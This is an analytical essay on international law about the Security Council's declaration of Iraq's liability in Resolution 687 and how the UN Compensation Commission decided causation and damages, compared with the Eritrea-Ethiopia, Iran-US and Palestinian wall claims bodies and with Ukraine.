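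Other scholars shared the general worry about the Council's semi-judicial and semi-legislative decisions. *The International Court of Justice and the Security Council* cites Harper's 1994 article, *Does the United Nations Security Council have the Competence to Act as Court and Legislature?*, for this concern. It applies to both the declaration of liability and the claims scheme, since a court decides liability as well as damages.

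The best reply to Bennouna is a 1971 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. The Council had declared South Africa's continued presence in Namibia illegal, and the Court advised that UN members had to recognise the illegality. The Court thus treated a political body's legal finding as binding. Graefrath notes that the Court's broad reading of the Council's powers has not met with general support, but the opinion still makes Bennouna's position difficult to hold without qualification.

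A separate dispute concerns what kind of liability the Council declared. Erik Koppe, an international lawyer, noticed that paragraph 16 calls Iraq "liable" rather than "responsible", and concluded that the Council had imposed strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Iraq would then have to pay for environmental damage from acts that the laws of war permitted, and even for damage by the coalition's forces. If Koppe is right, the Council went beyond existing law, even though it used the word "reaffirms".

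Cusato (2018), in *Overcoming the “Logic of Exception”*, rejects this reading because the paragraph describes the invasion as unlawful, so Iraq's liability for the resulting losses comes from that original breach. Gowlland-Debbas made the same point, calling the breach the "original sin". Cusato's reading seems better. A state that had no right to start a war can owe compensation even for acts that the laws of war permit, so the Council did not need to invent a new kind of liability to hold Iraq liable.

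### The argument for broad powers

Oscar Schachter, an American international lawyer, wrote in 1991 that the aim of restoring peace seemed to leave the Council "room for almost any action" reasonably linked to security in the Gulf. The Charter's text gives this view some support, because the measures listed in article 41 are only examples, as even Graefrath accepts.

Graefrath replies that such a broad reading would make the details of articles 41 and 42 pointless and turn the Council into a world government with no democratic control and no restraint except the veto. The veto would also limit what the Council could do after an AI catastrophe. Graefrath's criticism is fair against the widest version of Schachter's argument. It is weaker against paragraph 16, which depends only on the more modest claim that saying who was in the wrong can help to end a war.

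John Crook, another American lawyer, welcomed the UNCC in 1993 as "a new structure to enforce State responsibility" with a simple, fast procedure. Crook traced its jurisdiction to Resolution 674. Graefrath correctly objects that Resolution 674 only confirmed a duty to pay and gave nobody jurisdiction. Graefrath also objects that Resolution 687 could not confer jurisdiction on a body that did not exist yet. That seems a quibble, because the Council decided in the same resolution to create the commission and did so seven weeks later.

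The Secretary-General, whose report also relied on Iraq's acceptance of Resolution 687, played down the judicial side of the UNCC's work. He described it as a political organ with an "essentially fact-finding function" and thought that only the resolution of disputed claims might be quasi-judicial. Graefrath rightly answers that courts also examine claims, check evidence and value losses. Wrongly accepting a claim costs Iraq the same amount whether an administrator or a judge makes the mistake.

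Graefrath also considers whether Kuwait and its allies could have asked the Council to create a reparation commission for them, since the victors of both world wars had created their own. Trieste, a port that Italy and Yugoslavia both wanted after the Second World War, is a partial precedent. The Allied powers asked the Council to guarantee Trieste's status, and the Council accepted because it considered the task part of maintaining peace. Graefrath doubts that settling private claims for twenty years could also count as maintaining peace. Moreover, states cannot give the Council a power over Iraq that they do not have themselves.

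### The Yugoslavia tribunal

The closest thing to a judicial test came from a criminal case. In 1993 the Council used Chapter VII to create a tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Its first defendant, the Bosnian Serb Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to set up a court. *The International Court of Justice and the Security Council* reports that the trial judges held in August 1995 that they could not review the Council's decision, although they thought it appropriate. It also reports that in October the appeal judges decided by four votes to one that they could review it, and then held that the Council had acted within its powers.

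The appeal judges agreed with Tadić that the Charter limits the Council. But they held that once the Council has found a threat to the peace, it has wide discretion over how to respond. A tribunal could be a measure under article 41 even though that article does not mention one. The judges also rejected the argument that the Council needed judicial powers to create a judicial body. The General Assembly has no such powers either, yet it had set up a tribunal for disputes with UN staff.

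This reasoning weakens Graefrath's argument that the UNCC could have no more power than the Council. If the Council can create a criminal court without being a court, perhaps it can also create a claims commission even if it is not qualified to decide claims itself.

But the Tadić decision gives much less support to the declaration of liability. The Council left Tadić's guilt to independent judges, who heard the defence, whereas it decided itself that Iraq was liable and left the UNCC to work out the losses. Even the comparison between the tribunal and the UNCC is imperfect, because governments approved the UNCC's awards and Iraq saw only summaries of the claims.

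Another reason for caution is that the appeal judges were ruling on whether their own court should exist. Also, as Graefrath points out, the Secretary-General had cited Resolution 687 as a precedent when proposing the tribunal. Treating the tribunal as independent proof that Resolution 687 was lawful would therefore be circular.

The International Court of Justice never ruled on the compensation paragraphs. *The International Court of Justice and the Security Council* describes one way the Court might still have commented on them indirectly. If two states brought a case about deliberate environmental damage, the Court could take a different legal view from the one the Council took of Iraq. That would cast doubt on the precedent without cancelling Iraq's debt.

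### Was Iraq an exception?

Several governments supported Resolution 687 because they thought the situation was exceptional. Zaire's ambassador said that an extraordinary crisis required "extraordinary solutions". Zimbabwe's ambassador called the invasion a unique situation and admitted that some of the provisions would ordinarily have caused "enormous discomfort". This view explains some of the votes, but it is a poor legal argument because the Charter does not give the Council extra powers in unusual cases. Ecuador's ambassador made a similar point about the border between Iraq and Kuwait, saying that Chapter VII could not give the Council more powers than the Charter set out.

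Cusato argues that the UNCC succeeded in awarding compensation for environmental damage because it applied international law in an exceptional way. The argument covers the UNCC's choice of legal rules, its approach to causation and remedies, and the punitive or one-sided character of the scheme, but it does not address whether the Council had the power to create the UNCC. The UN Environment Programme has suggested that governments consider a permanent body with a similar structure, but Cusato doubts that the UNCC is a good model for other wars. Cusato's argument does not make paragraph 16 unlawful, but it is a reason to be careful about expecting the Council to repeat it.

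The Council returned to questions of compensation in 1992. In late 1991, Britain and the United States had accused two Libyans of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and demanded that Libya hand over the suspects, accept responsibility for its officials' actions and pay appropriate compensation. In January 1992 the Council urged Libya to respond fully to these demands. In March it made compliance compulsory and threatened sanctions. Libya asked the International Court of Justice for temporary protection, but the Court refused because the duty to obey the Council appeared to override the treaty Libya relied on.

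The Council put heavy pressure on Libya to pay, but it did not itself find that Libya had carried out the bombing, and it did not create a claims body. Libya handed over the suspects in 1999, and in 2003 it accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials and agreed to pay the victims' families. The Council then lifted the sanctions.

The Council came closer to repeating its 1991 declaration in June 2000, after the Ugandan and Rwandan armies had fought each other in the Congolese city of Kisangani. In Resolution 1304, adopted under Chapter VII, it said that both countries "should make reparations" for the deaths and damage they had inflicted on civilians there. It asked the Secretary-General to assess the damage as a basis for payment. But "should" is weaker than "liable", and the Council did not decide each country's share or set up a fund.

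The Democratic Republic of the Congo also went to the International Court of Justice, as Yemen had wanted claimants to do in 1991. In 2005 the Court held Uganda responsible for unlawful acts in Congo, including the plunder of natural resources. As Cusato notes, the two countries had still not agreed on reparation by 2015, so the Court took up the question itself that year. It awarded Congo $325 million in 2022. Congo's separate case against Rwanda failed in 2006 because the Court lacked jurisdiction.

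Rwanda came before the Council again in February 2025 over its army's support for the M23 rebel group in eastern Congo. In Resolution 2773 the Council called on the Rwandan army to end that support and withdraw from Congolese territory.

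## What the declaration settled and what it left to the Commission

The UNCC's commissioners had to treat Iraq as liable, even if lawyers could argue about whether the Security Council had exceeded its powers, because paragraph 16 of Resolution 687 was part of the law they had to apply. They still had to decide which losses the invasion had directly caused and how much Iraq owed for them. Iraq disputed causation in some of the largest claims.

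### How paragraph 16 became working law

The Secretary-General expected causation to need separate treatment. In the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Paragraph 19* (1991), he proposed that the UNCC determine whether a claimant's losses were direct and resulted from the invasion and occupation before commissioners checked or valued them. He recommended that the Governing Council write detailed guidelines on what "direct" meant.

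This does not fit well with his description, in the same report, of a political organ that would mainly find facts. Two commissioners could agree about every event that led to a loss and still disagree about whether the loss was direct. Settling that disagreement requires a rule, which the Governing Council did not write until later in 1991.

The Secretary-General also noted that claims could be brought outside the UNCC. He thought some claimants would probably sue Iraq in their own national courts as well, and he asked the Governing Council to make sure that nobody collected more than they had lost.

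The Governing Council adopted the rules for handling claims in June 1992. Article 31 told the commissioners which law to apply:

- Resolution 687 and other relevant Security Council resolutions
- the criteria the Governing Council had set for each category of claim, and its other decisions
- other relevant rules of international law, "where necessary"

In practice, a panel started from paragraph 16, used the Governing Council's decisions to interpret it, and turned to general international law last, to fill the gaps. The panel had no authority to set paragraph 16 aside, so Iraq could not persuade it to do so.

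The UN Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners* (1998) shows how this worked for companies. It covers the first group of "E2" claims, a label the UNCC used for one set of corporate claims. The UNCC's staff had picked these claims because they raised legal questions that many others shared, and the three commissioners expected later panels to follow their answers. The four claimants were:

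- Continental Construction, an Indian engineering company
- Gulf Cable, a Kuwaiti manufacturer
- Hyundai Engineering and Construction, from South Korea
- Technopromexport, a Russian supplier of power stations

The panel said it had to decide whether each type of loss fell within the UNCC's jurisdiction, whether the claimant had suffered the loss, and whether the amount was right.

The panel dealt with Iraq's liability in a single paragraph. It quoted paragraph 16 of Resolution 687 and concluded that the issue was "therefore resolved", but only for losses within the UNCC's jurisdiction. The panel also held that paragraph 16 defined that jurisdiction, so the provision that made Iraq liable also limited what the UNCC could award. The panel spent the next 37 pages working out those limits.

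Iraq took part in this argument, though not on equal terms. It usually saw only summary reports of claims, but a panel could class a claim as unusually large or complex and send Iraq the documents, as the E2 panel did for all four companies. When Iraq asked for at least two more months to prepare its defence, the panel refused to extend the deadline, but it considered the answers Iraq sent 19 days late. It declined to consider Iraq's general objections to the UNCC's procedure.

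### Five circumstances that made a loss direct

The Governing Council's main ruling on directness for larger claims is known as Decision 7. It appears in the UN Compensation Commission's *Criteria for additional Categories of Claims* (1992). Under Decision 7, direct losses include any loss suffered as a result of:

- military operations, or the threat of military action, by either side between 2 August 1990 and 2 March 1991
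- people leaving Iraq or Kuwait in that period, being unable to leave, or deciding not to return
- the actions of Iraqi officials, employees or agents in connection with the invasion or occupation
- the breakdown of civil order in Kuwait or Iraq
- hostage-taking or other illegal detention

The Governing Council had already used this list for small claims, which is why the Sri Lankan driver could claim for furniture without knowing who had taken it. The list was not exhaustive, so a claimant whose loss fell outside it could still try to prove that the loss was direct.

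Most of the items describe the claimant's circumstances and do not require anyone to identify who caused the loss. A factory owner whose roof was hit by a shell did not need to find out who fired it. Only the item about Iraqi officials and agents explicitly depends on who acted, though the one about hostage-taking implies it.

The Governing Council added a separate list for environmental damage. It covered the cost of fighting oil fires and stopping oil from flowing into the sea, reasonable measures to clean up and restore the environment, monitoring of the damage and of public health, and lost natural resources.

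The E2 panel turned the general list into rules of proof that varied by country. A company in Kuwait had to show that its business there was operating on 2 August 1990 and had suffered loss. The panel would then normally accept the causal link. A company in Iraq had to show that its workforce had left during the period and that its losses resulted from the departure, but it did not have to explain why the workers had left.

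Iraq objected that it had never asked the companies to leave and had insisted that they stay. It also argued that they had abandoned their equipment without following the procedures in their contracts, and that some of the equipment was still available to them. The panel answered that the Governing Council had exactly such hurried departures in mind. It did not think companies had to return to Iraq after the war to look for their equipment, partly because Iraq might have penalised them for failing to finish the work.

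Claims for losses in Saudi Arabia were harder to prove, because Iraq had attacked the country but had not occupied it. A company had to connect its loss to a specific military event or to a serious and credible threat. The panel accepted that Iraq's threat to Saudi Arabia was credible, because Iraq had massed troops on the border and fired Scud missiles at the country. But a threat that Iraq lacked the weapons to carry out would not have counted.

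In effect, the panel presumed causation where the invasion had done the most damage, and asked for more evidence the further claimants were from those areas. This was a reasonable way to handle thousands of corporate claims. It also shows that Iraq's liability, though beyond dispute, never established causation by itself.

Gulf Cable benefited most from these rules. It reported that about 150 employees of an Iraqi cable company had come to Kuwait City and removed the machinery from its factories. Iraq replied that the damage might have happened before its forces entered the premises or after they had left Kuwait. This argument did not help Iraq much, because the list also included the breakdown of civil order.

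The panel was stricter with Gulf Cable's other losses. Customers had not paid for cable delivered before the invasion, but Gulf Cable had not shown that the invasion was the reason. The customers might have chosen to spend their money on something else. Gulf Cable also sought lost profits up to the end of 1996, but the panel ended the compensation period in March 1992, when the factory could again produce as much as it had before the war.

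### The burning oil wells

The clearest test of the words "by either side" came in 1996, in a claim by the Kuwait Oil Company. The company sought $951.6 million for planning and carrying out the work to put out its oil-well fires, seal the wells and make them safe. The figures below come from the UN Compensation Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report and Recommendations* (1996).

According to the company, managers of Kuwait's oil industry formed a crisis team in London after the invasion. They soon learned that Iraqi forces were placing explosives around the wellheads, and began to hire firefighters and engineers. Kuwait had 914 operational wells. By the time Iraqi forces withdrew, the company stated, they had blown up 798 of them:

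- 603 were on fire
- 45 were gushing oil but not burning
- 150 were damaged but neither burning nor gushing

The damage was worse than the team had expected. About 27 firefighting teams from ten countries worked on the wells and put out the last fire on 6 November 1991, eight months after Kuwait's liberation.

Iraq denied responsibility, arguing that allied bombing had caused the fires and broken the chain of causation between the invasion and the losses. In law, a later act by someone else can sometimes relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability. If Iraq was right, the company's losses were indirect and fell outside paragraph 16.

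The panel asked both sides for documents, sent a team to Kuwait to inspect the company's accounts, and held a hearing. Iraq attended as "observers under protest", asked for a postponement and more time to prepare, and stopped attending when the panel refused.

The panel gave two answers to Iraq's argument. First, on the facts, it accepted that allied bombing might have caused part of the damage, but found that Iraqi explosives had directly caused most of the fires. It thought the evidence Iraq cited was consistent with this finding.

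Second, the panel rejected the argument about the chain of causation on legal grounds. Decision 7 made Iraq liable for losses from military operations by either side, so Iraq would have to pay even for damage done by allied bombs.

The first answer would not have been enough to award the whole cost of the work, because it covered only "most of the fires" and the panel did not work out how many wells the allies had hit. The second answer made an estimate of that number unnecessary. An ordinary court might have needed one, and experts could have argued for years over craters and metal fragments.

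In *Well Blowout Control Claim*, a note on the case, Alford (1998) reads the panel's full report as relying on general principles of international law as well as on Decision 7. On this reading, the ruling depends less on the Governing Council's preferences. A state that unlawfully invades a country can expect others to fight back, so there is a good argument for making it pay for the damage the fighting causes.

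The panel recommended an award of $610.0 million. At first sight the company seems to have lost more than a third of its claim, but most of the difference has little to do with liability:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Original claim | 951.6 |
| Reduced by the company | −0.9 |
| Refused by the panel | −3.1 |
| Moved to the company's other claims | −337.6 |
| Awarded | 610.0 |

Much of the money that the panel moved had been spent on equipment, such as heavy vehicles, that the company later used to rebuild the oilfields. The panel could not check that later use, so it left those costs for other panels to verify.

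The largest refusal, $2.8 million, was for the company's own firefighting team. The company had not explained exactly what the payments were for, and it seemed to the panel that it would have had to pay these salaries even without an invasion. Iraq's main argument about causation could have defeated the entire claim, but the panel rejected it completely and refused this amount over a routine payroll question.

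### Losses that the embargo also caused

The Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq and occupied Kuwait on 6 August 1990, four days after the invasion. Many businesses suffered losses from both. The UN Compensation Commission's Governing Council excluded losses caused by the embargo from compensation in Decision 7. It explained how to separate the two causes in Decision 15, *Compensation for Business Losses Resulting from Iraq's Unlawful Invasion and Occupation* (1993).

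If the embargo alone caused a loss, Iraq did not have to pay. The Governing Council acknowledged that the embargo was a response to the invasion, but considered such a loss too indirect a result of the invasion. It also excluded losses from the embargo's wider economic effects. An exporter that had to find new customers because it could no longer sell to Iraq would get nothing.

If the invasion would have caused the loss even without an embargo, Iraq had to compensate the claimant. When the full loss could be attributed to both the invasion and the embargo, the Governing Council called them "parallel causes" and in principle awarded full compensation. It gave the example of ships that changed course because it was unsafe to enter Kuwaiti or Iraqi ports. The embargo would also have stopped many of those cargoes, but this did not reduce what Iraq owed.

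The E2 panel still had to define "parallel cause." It held that two events were parallel causes of a loss only if the loss was attributable to each of them separately, not if both had merely contributed to it.

Suppose a supplier in Turkey had sold steel to a Kuwaiti builder who survived the invasion but was left short of cash. The builder could still have paid from a bank account abroad if the embargo had not frozen it. Neither the invasion nor the embargo alone would have prevented payment. On the panel's reading, the two are not parallel causes, and the claim appears to fail because the supplier would have been paid without the embargo. But if the invasion had ruined the builder, the supplier could recover everything, whether or not the account was frozen.

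This treatment of concurrent causes avoids dividing losses into percentages, but it leaves some claimants with nothing even though their losses would not have happened without the invasion.

In one of its claims, Technopromexport sought the cost of storing equipment in the Soviet Union. It had made the equipment for an Iraqi power station and could not ship it. The panel rejected the claim because there would have been no storage costs without the embargo. It added that the company had kept the equipment in the hope of resuming business with Iraq, which made storage a commercial decision.

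The Governing Council included harm from the allied bombing in Iraq's liability but excluded most of the harm from the embargo. That difference is hard to justify on causation alone. Both were responses to the invasion that Iraq could have foreseen, and if anything, the embargo followed more quickly. The distinction looks more like a decision about how far Iraq's liability should extend than a finding about causation.

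Alford points out that earlier claims bodies had distinguished direct from indirect losses differently. The UNCC treated losses from a breakdown of civil order as direct, but one commission had treated such losses as indirect after the Boxer uprising in China. Alford also quotes a 1923 decision on claims over war-risk insurance, which dismissed the distinction between direct and indirect damage as "frequently illusory and fanciful". That is a fair criticism of the word "direct", but the UNCC did not have to rely on the word alone, because the Governing Council had written down which circumstances counted.

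### Old debts and money in Iraqi banks

Paragraph 16 left Iraq's debts from before 2 August 1990 to "the normal mechanisms". Some governments thought this meant only that creditors could use those mechanisms as well as the UNCC. The E2 panel disagreed and held that the UNCC had no jurisdiction over these debts. Iraq had acknowledged foreign debts of about $42 billion, and paying those from the compensation fund would have left much less for victims of the invasion.

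The panel also relied on how the Security Council had set Iraq's contribution to the fund. The Secretary-General had estimated that imports would take about 48 per cent of Iraq's export earnings and debt payments 22 per cent, leaving 30 per cent for compensation. The calculation assumed that Iraq would pay its old creditors separately.

Deciding when a debt had arisen was much harder. Governments suggested several dates, including the day the parties signed the contract, the day the creditor met all the conditions for payment, and the day the creditor could sue. Iraq's finances complicated the question because, during and after its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq had persuaded contractors to wait for payment, sometimes under complex arrangements to pay in oil. A debt for a road built in 1983 might therefore have a repayment agreement dated 1989.

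The panel looked at how Iraq had paid its bills before it became so indebted, when a contractor could expect payment within about three months at most. It therefore ruled that debts for work done before 2 May 1990, three months before the invasion, were old, even if Iraq had later promised to pay on new terms. Claims for work done after that date fell within the UNCC's jurisdiction, but the company still had to show that its loss was direct.

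This rule sometimes produced arbitrary results for work done close to the cutoff. But it was simple to apply, and the panel said it had chosen the period to let in some borderline claims rather than exclude deserving ones.

The panel awarded Continental Construction nothing for the roughly $37 million in Iraqi dinars it held in Iraqi banks. The company argued that leaving Iraq had made the money useless. The panel compared this with the claims of Egyptian workers who also had money in Iraqi banks. The workers had expected the banks to pay them eventually in US dollars, and had an agreement guaranteeing it. Continental Construction had never been able to change its dinars into dollars or take them out of Iraq, so the invasion had not changed the status of its money. The company had meant to spend the dinars on its Iraqi projects, and they were still in its accounts.

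The company also asked for the profits it might have earned on a project in Sri Lanka. Its losses in Iraq had prevented it from obtaining the financial guarantee it needed to bid. The panel accepted that the lost bid had some connection with the invasion, but decided that it resulted from the invasion's economic consequences for the company and not from the invasion itself.

### Hyundai's claim, step by step

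On the day of the invasion, Hyundai was working on 21 construction projects: five in Iraq, nine in Kuwait and seven in Saudi Arabia. It first asked for about $238 million. In 1994 it added another $889 million, mostly for contracts with Iraqi public bodies. The panel awarded $34.4 million, or about 3 per cent of the total. Grouping its categories together gives these rounded figures:

| Head of loss | Claimed ($ million) | Awarded ($ million) |
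|---|---|---|
| Added claim for contracts with Iraqi public bodies | 861.0 | 0 |
| Lost or damaged property | 166.4 | 23.0 |
| Lost profits | 48.1 | 0 |
| Wages, site costs and financing | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| Evacuating workers | 3.5 | 1.1 |

Three quarters of the claim failed at the jurisdiction stage. Hyundai said Iraq owed it for construction work, some of it from the early 1980s. The panel asked when Hyundai had finished the work, but Hyundai did not establish the dates. It argued that its later agreements with Iraq, including the oil arrangements, had created new debts, but under the panel's rule they had not. The evidence suggested that Hyundai had done the work before May 1990. Hyundai could still pursue Iraq for this money, but not through the UNCC.

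**Direct loss in Iraq and Kuwait**

Hyundai had continued to pay foreign workers who could no longer do useful work. The panel allowed their wages until they went home, along with the cost of feeding and housing them in Iraq. It refused the wages that Hyundai paid its Korean employees after they returned to Korea, because Hyundai had not explained why it could not give them other work. It also accepted a connection between the invasion and the costs from the deaths of two workers who had been building a bomb shelter.

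Hyundai had paid in advance for land and workers' camps in Kuwait that it could not use. The panel allowed that cost, and the cost of renovating the camps after the war. Hyundai also claimed for equipment and materials that the owners of a Kuwaiti project had promised but that it never received, though the owners had already deducted the price from its payments. The panel decided the owners still owed Hyundai the equipment or its value, so Iraq did not have to pay.

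**Direct loss in Saudi Arabia.** Smoke and oil from Kuwait's burning wells dirtied Hyundai's buildings and vehicles in Saudi Arabia. The panel allowed about $162,000 for cleaning and repainting them. It refused costs that looked like ordinary vehicle maintenance, such as oil changes. Hyundai also claimed the cost of evacuating some employees, but it was bringing new workers into the country at the same time and did not explain why the others had to leave.

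The panel also compensated Hyundai for lost working time in Saudi Arabia only where Hyundai had shown that the delay was a direct result of the invasion. Hyundai had proved that some projects were delayed, mostly after the allied air campaign began in January 1991, but Saudi Arabia is large and the danger varied from place to place.

**Proof and valuation.** Hyundai estimated its lost profits in Kuwait from similar projects elsewhere in the Middle East, but it did not give the panel the information it wanted about how the Kuwaiti project itself had been doing. For projects in Iraq, the construction companies could not show that they were likely to make a profit, because Iraq was falling further behind on its payments.

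The panel often reduced property claims because the companies could not prove that they had owned everything they listed, or that it had been there when Iraq invaded. It also made deductions when a claimant asked for the price of new equipment to replace old. In one small part of its evacuation claim, Hyundai sought the cost of flying Thai workers home, which it expected Thailand's government to charge it for. The panel awarded nothing for those flights because Hyundai had not shown that it had paid anything.

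The other three companies received larger shares of what they had claimed. Continental Construction received about 3 per cent, Technopromexport 25 per cent and Gulf Cable 44 per cent. Together the four companies had sought just over $2 billion and received $187.5 million before interest. Iraq's liability was certain throughout, yet the panel awarded less than 10 per cent of the money claimed. Old debts were the main reason for Hyundai's low award, but the panel also refused claims for losses that were not direct enough or were poorly documented.

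### Other people's contributions

Many people besides Iraqi soldiers contributed to the losses in these claims. Allied pilots bombed targets, looters robbed empty buildings, and governments enforced the embargo. Customers decided not to pay their bills, and some claimants were slow to repair their own factories.

In an ordinary lawsuit, any of these people might have been a defendant or someone the defendant blamed. At the UNCC, nobody could claim against them, because paragraph 16 named only Iraq. The commissioners had to decide whether Iraq was liable for losses that other people had helped to cause. They held it liable for losses from looting and allied bombing, but generally not for losses from the embargo or a customer's independent business decision. They could also reduce an award because of a claimant's avoidable delay.

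This is why Iraq's argument that someone else was responsible for the oil well fires mattered less than it would have in a normal trial. The panel could accept that the allies had caused part of the damage and still make Iraq pay for it, without deciding whether the allied bombing was lawful or how many wells it had set on fire.

The approach was quick, but the states that chose the rules had interests of their own. Britain, France and the United States had taken part in the air campaign, and all three sat on the Governing Council that made Iraq pay for damage caused by both sides. But the rules did not always favour Iraq's opponents. Excluding losses from the embargo spared Iraq a potentially huge number of claims, at the expense of companies around the world that had lost business through no fault of their own.

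If the Security Council had not adopted paragraph 16, the Kuwait Oil Company might have had to bring its claim before a tribunal with no prior finding against Iraq. The company would have needed to prove that the invasion was unlawful, which would have been easy, and that Iraq was responsible for the fires. The tribunal might still have held Iraq liable for the wells that allied aircraft hit, on the ground that bombing was a foreseeable response to an invasion. But it would have had to weigh evidence and legal arguments first, and Iraq could have contested every step.

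## How other claims bodies establish responsibility without the Council

Most claims bodies start work without a binding statement about who broke the law. Some decide that question themselves, and others rely on a court that has already ruled on it. For Ukraine, a group of states has written Russia's responsibility into a treaty that Russia has not joined. These approaches take very different lengths of time, and not all of them produce a finding that binds the respondent state.

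### Eritrea and Ethiopia

Eritrea became independent of Ethiopia in 1993, but nobody had ever marked the border around the town of Badme. Fighting there in May 1998 grew into a two-year war that killed tens of thousands of people. The two governments signed a peace agreement on 12 December 2000, and its article 5 created the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. The commission's five arbitrators had to decide claims by each government, and by its citizens and companies, for losses caused by violations of the laws of war or other international law.

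The agreement did not assign responsibility to either side, and each government brought claims against the other. John Crook, one of the arbitrators, had praised the UNCC's simple, fast procedure in 1993.

This procedure was slower. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission*, the governments filed their claims by 12 December 2001, and the arbitrators decided to address liability before damages. They heard the prisoner-of-war claims in December 2002 and the last liability claims in April 2005. They issued their liability awards between July 2003 and December 2005.

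*Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission*, a note from the American Society of International Law, describes findings against both governments. Those against Ethiopia include mistreating prisoners of war, looting, and improperly detaining or expelling civilians. Eritrea had failed to protect the civilians it expelled. The arbitrators also dismissed many claims because they lacked jurisdiction, found the evidence too weak, or thought the conduct was lawful.

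Ethiopia also wanted Eritrea held liable for starting the war, the closest equivalent to the Security Council's decision about Iraq. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission ruled on this claim in its *Partial Award, Jus Ad Bellum* (2005), named after the law on when a state may use force.

The arbitrators first had to decide whether the Commission had jurisdiction over the question. Eritrea argued that it did not, because the peace agreement provided for a separate, impartial body to investigate the origins of the conflict. The arbitrators disagreed, because that body would have investigated facts and had no power to decide legal liability. Nobody had ever set it up, either.

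The arbitrators found that at about 5:30 a.m. on 12 May 1998, at least two Eritrean brigades with tanks and artillery had attacked Badme and other places nearby. The defenders were mostly militia and some police. Eritrea offered three defences:

- **Ethiopia was occupying Eritrean land around Badme.** The arbitrators held that a state may not settle a border dispute by force, even if it has a valid claim to the land. Border disputes are so common that such an exception would badly weaken the ban on using force.
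- **Ethiopian militia had fired first, on 6 and 7 May, and killed eight Eritrean soldiers.** The arbitrators held that clashes between small patrols were not an "armed attack", which is what the UN Charter requires before a state may fight in self-defence.
- **Ethiopia had declared war on 13 May.** The arbitrators read the Ethiopian resolution of that day as a demand for Eritrea to withdraw. They noted that the two countries had kept up diplomatic relations afterwards.

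The two governments disagreed about where the clashes of 6 and 7 May had taken place and how many soldiers were involved. The arbitrators left this unresolved because on either government's account the clashes were too small to count as an armed attack. They could therefore decide the legal question without establishing seven-year-old facts that both governments had reasons to distort.

The arbitrators held that Eritrea had violated the Charter and had to compensate Ethiopia for the damage. The ruling was awkward because a separate commission had drawn the border in 2002 so that the town of Badme was in Eritrea. The arbitrators answered that Ethiopia had been peacefully administering the town when Eritrea attacked. Critics complained that the award was too brief for such controversial issues, and that it undermined the border decision while Ethiopia was still resisting it.

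### A narrower liability than Iraq's

Ethiopia alleged that Eritrea had carried out a planned 30-day offensive along the whole border, from Badme in the west to Bure in the east. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found that Ethiopia had not proved this. Eritrea might have planned the later attacks in advance, or both armies might have been reacting to events once the war had begun. The Commission's finding of unlawful force therefore covered only the attack in the Badme area.

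The arbitrators still had to decide how much of the war's damage resulted from that attack. They asked both governments for further arguments, and in 2007 they adopted a test of proximate cause. An important factor was whether Eritrea should reasonably have foreseen the damage when it attacked.

Ethiopia had to show that Eritrean forces had broken the laws of war, or that the damage was a close enough consequence of what happened at Badme. This test was much less generous to claimants than the UNCC's rule on damage from military operations by either side.

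The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission issued its *Final Award* on Ethiopia's damages claims on 17 August 2009, along with a companion award on Eritrea's. Eritrea had started the war unlawfully, but Ethiopia owed it about $163 million for violations Ethiopia had committed, $11 million less than Eritrea owed Ethiopia. At the UNCC, by contrast, Iraq could not recover anything for damage that allied forces had done to it, regardless of how those forces had behaved.

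One explanation for the difference is that Iraq took over an entire country and held it for seven months, whereas Eritrea attacked a disputed border area. The arbitrators were also worried about making an aggressor pay for all the harm in a war, including harm from lawful fighting. If a government owes the same amount whether or not its soldiers obey the laws of war, it has less reason to make them obey.

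The Security Council could call Iraq's invasion unlawful in one sentence, without hearing evidence, whereas the arbitrators had to give reasons and could not fill a gap in Ethiopia's evidence with a political judgement. The arbitrators' approach was fairer to the respondent, but it would have been harder on claimants who had fled without their papers.

The Commission could have treated individuals more like the UNCC did. According to ASIL, the Commission initially proposed a mass-claims process with fixed amounts for different categories of people. The two governments instead brought almost all their claims on their own behalf, so an Ethiopian farmer could receive compensation only if Eritrea paid and Ethiopia passed the money on.

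### The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal has also decided liability case by case. The two governments created it in January 1981, as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran, and it received nearly 4,000 claims, many of them about broken contracts and seized property. It had no general finding against Iran to rely on, so people in similar positions could get different results. Kenneth Yeager and Alfred Short worked for American companies in Iran and left during the revolution in February 1979. Yeager won his expulsion claim because Revolutionary Guards had taken him from his home, and the Tribunal treated their conduct as Iran's. Short lost because he could not identify anyone acting for the new government who had made him leave. Under the UNCC's rules for departures, neither man would have had to show who drove him out.

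### The wall in occupied Palestinian territory

A claims body may also begin with a court's ruling. In 2002 Israel started building a barrier of fences and concrete walls, much of it inside the occupied West Bank. Israel said the barrier would stop attacks on Israelis. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution in October 2003 that would have declared the route illegal. Two months later the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion.

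On 9 July 2004, the Court concluded by fourteen votes to one that building the wall in occupied territory was unlawful and that Israel had to make reparation to everyone who had suffered damage. Israel had to return the land, orchards and other property it had taken, or pay compensation if it could not.

This is close in content to paragraph 16 of Resolution 687. The Court identified the respondent, the act and the duty to compensate in only seven months. But advisory opinions do not bind states, and Israel rejected this one. The General Assembly could not make it binding either, because it can only make recommendations on such matters.

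In December 2006 the General Assembly created the UN Register of Damage, with an office in Vienna. Its staff help Palestinians fill in claim forms, and a three-member board decides which claims meet the conditions for entry, including a causal link between the wall and the loss. The board cannot value claims or award compensation. The UN Secretary-General said before the vote that the register would be neither a compensation commission nor a court.

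The register has collected tens of thousands of claims. These may be valuable if Israel ever agrees to pay or a later body gets the power to decide them, because a farmer's evidence about an olive grove is much easier to collect while the farmer is alive. But nobody has received compensation through the register, and a finding of responsibility is of little use to claimants if no institution can act on it.

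### Ukraine after the veto

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution deploring the aggression, and Russia vetoed it. Russia would also have vetoed a Ukrainian version of Resolution 687. Roos Fransen argues in *Designed for Justice, Dependent on Politics* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that copying the UNCC is therefore not feasible, and that the Council of Europe may be the only realistic alternative.

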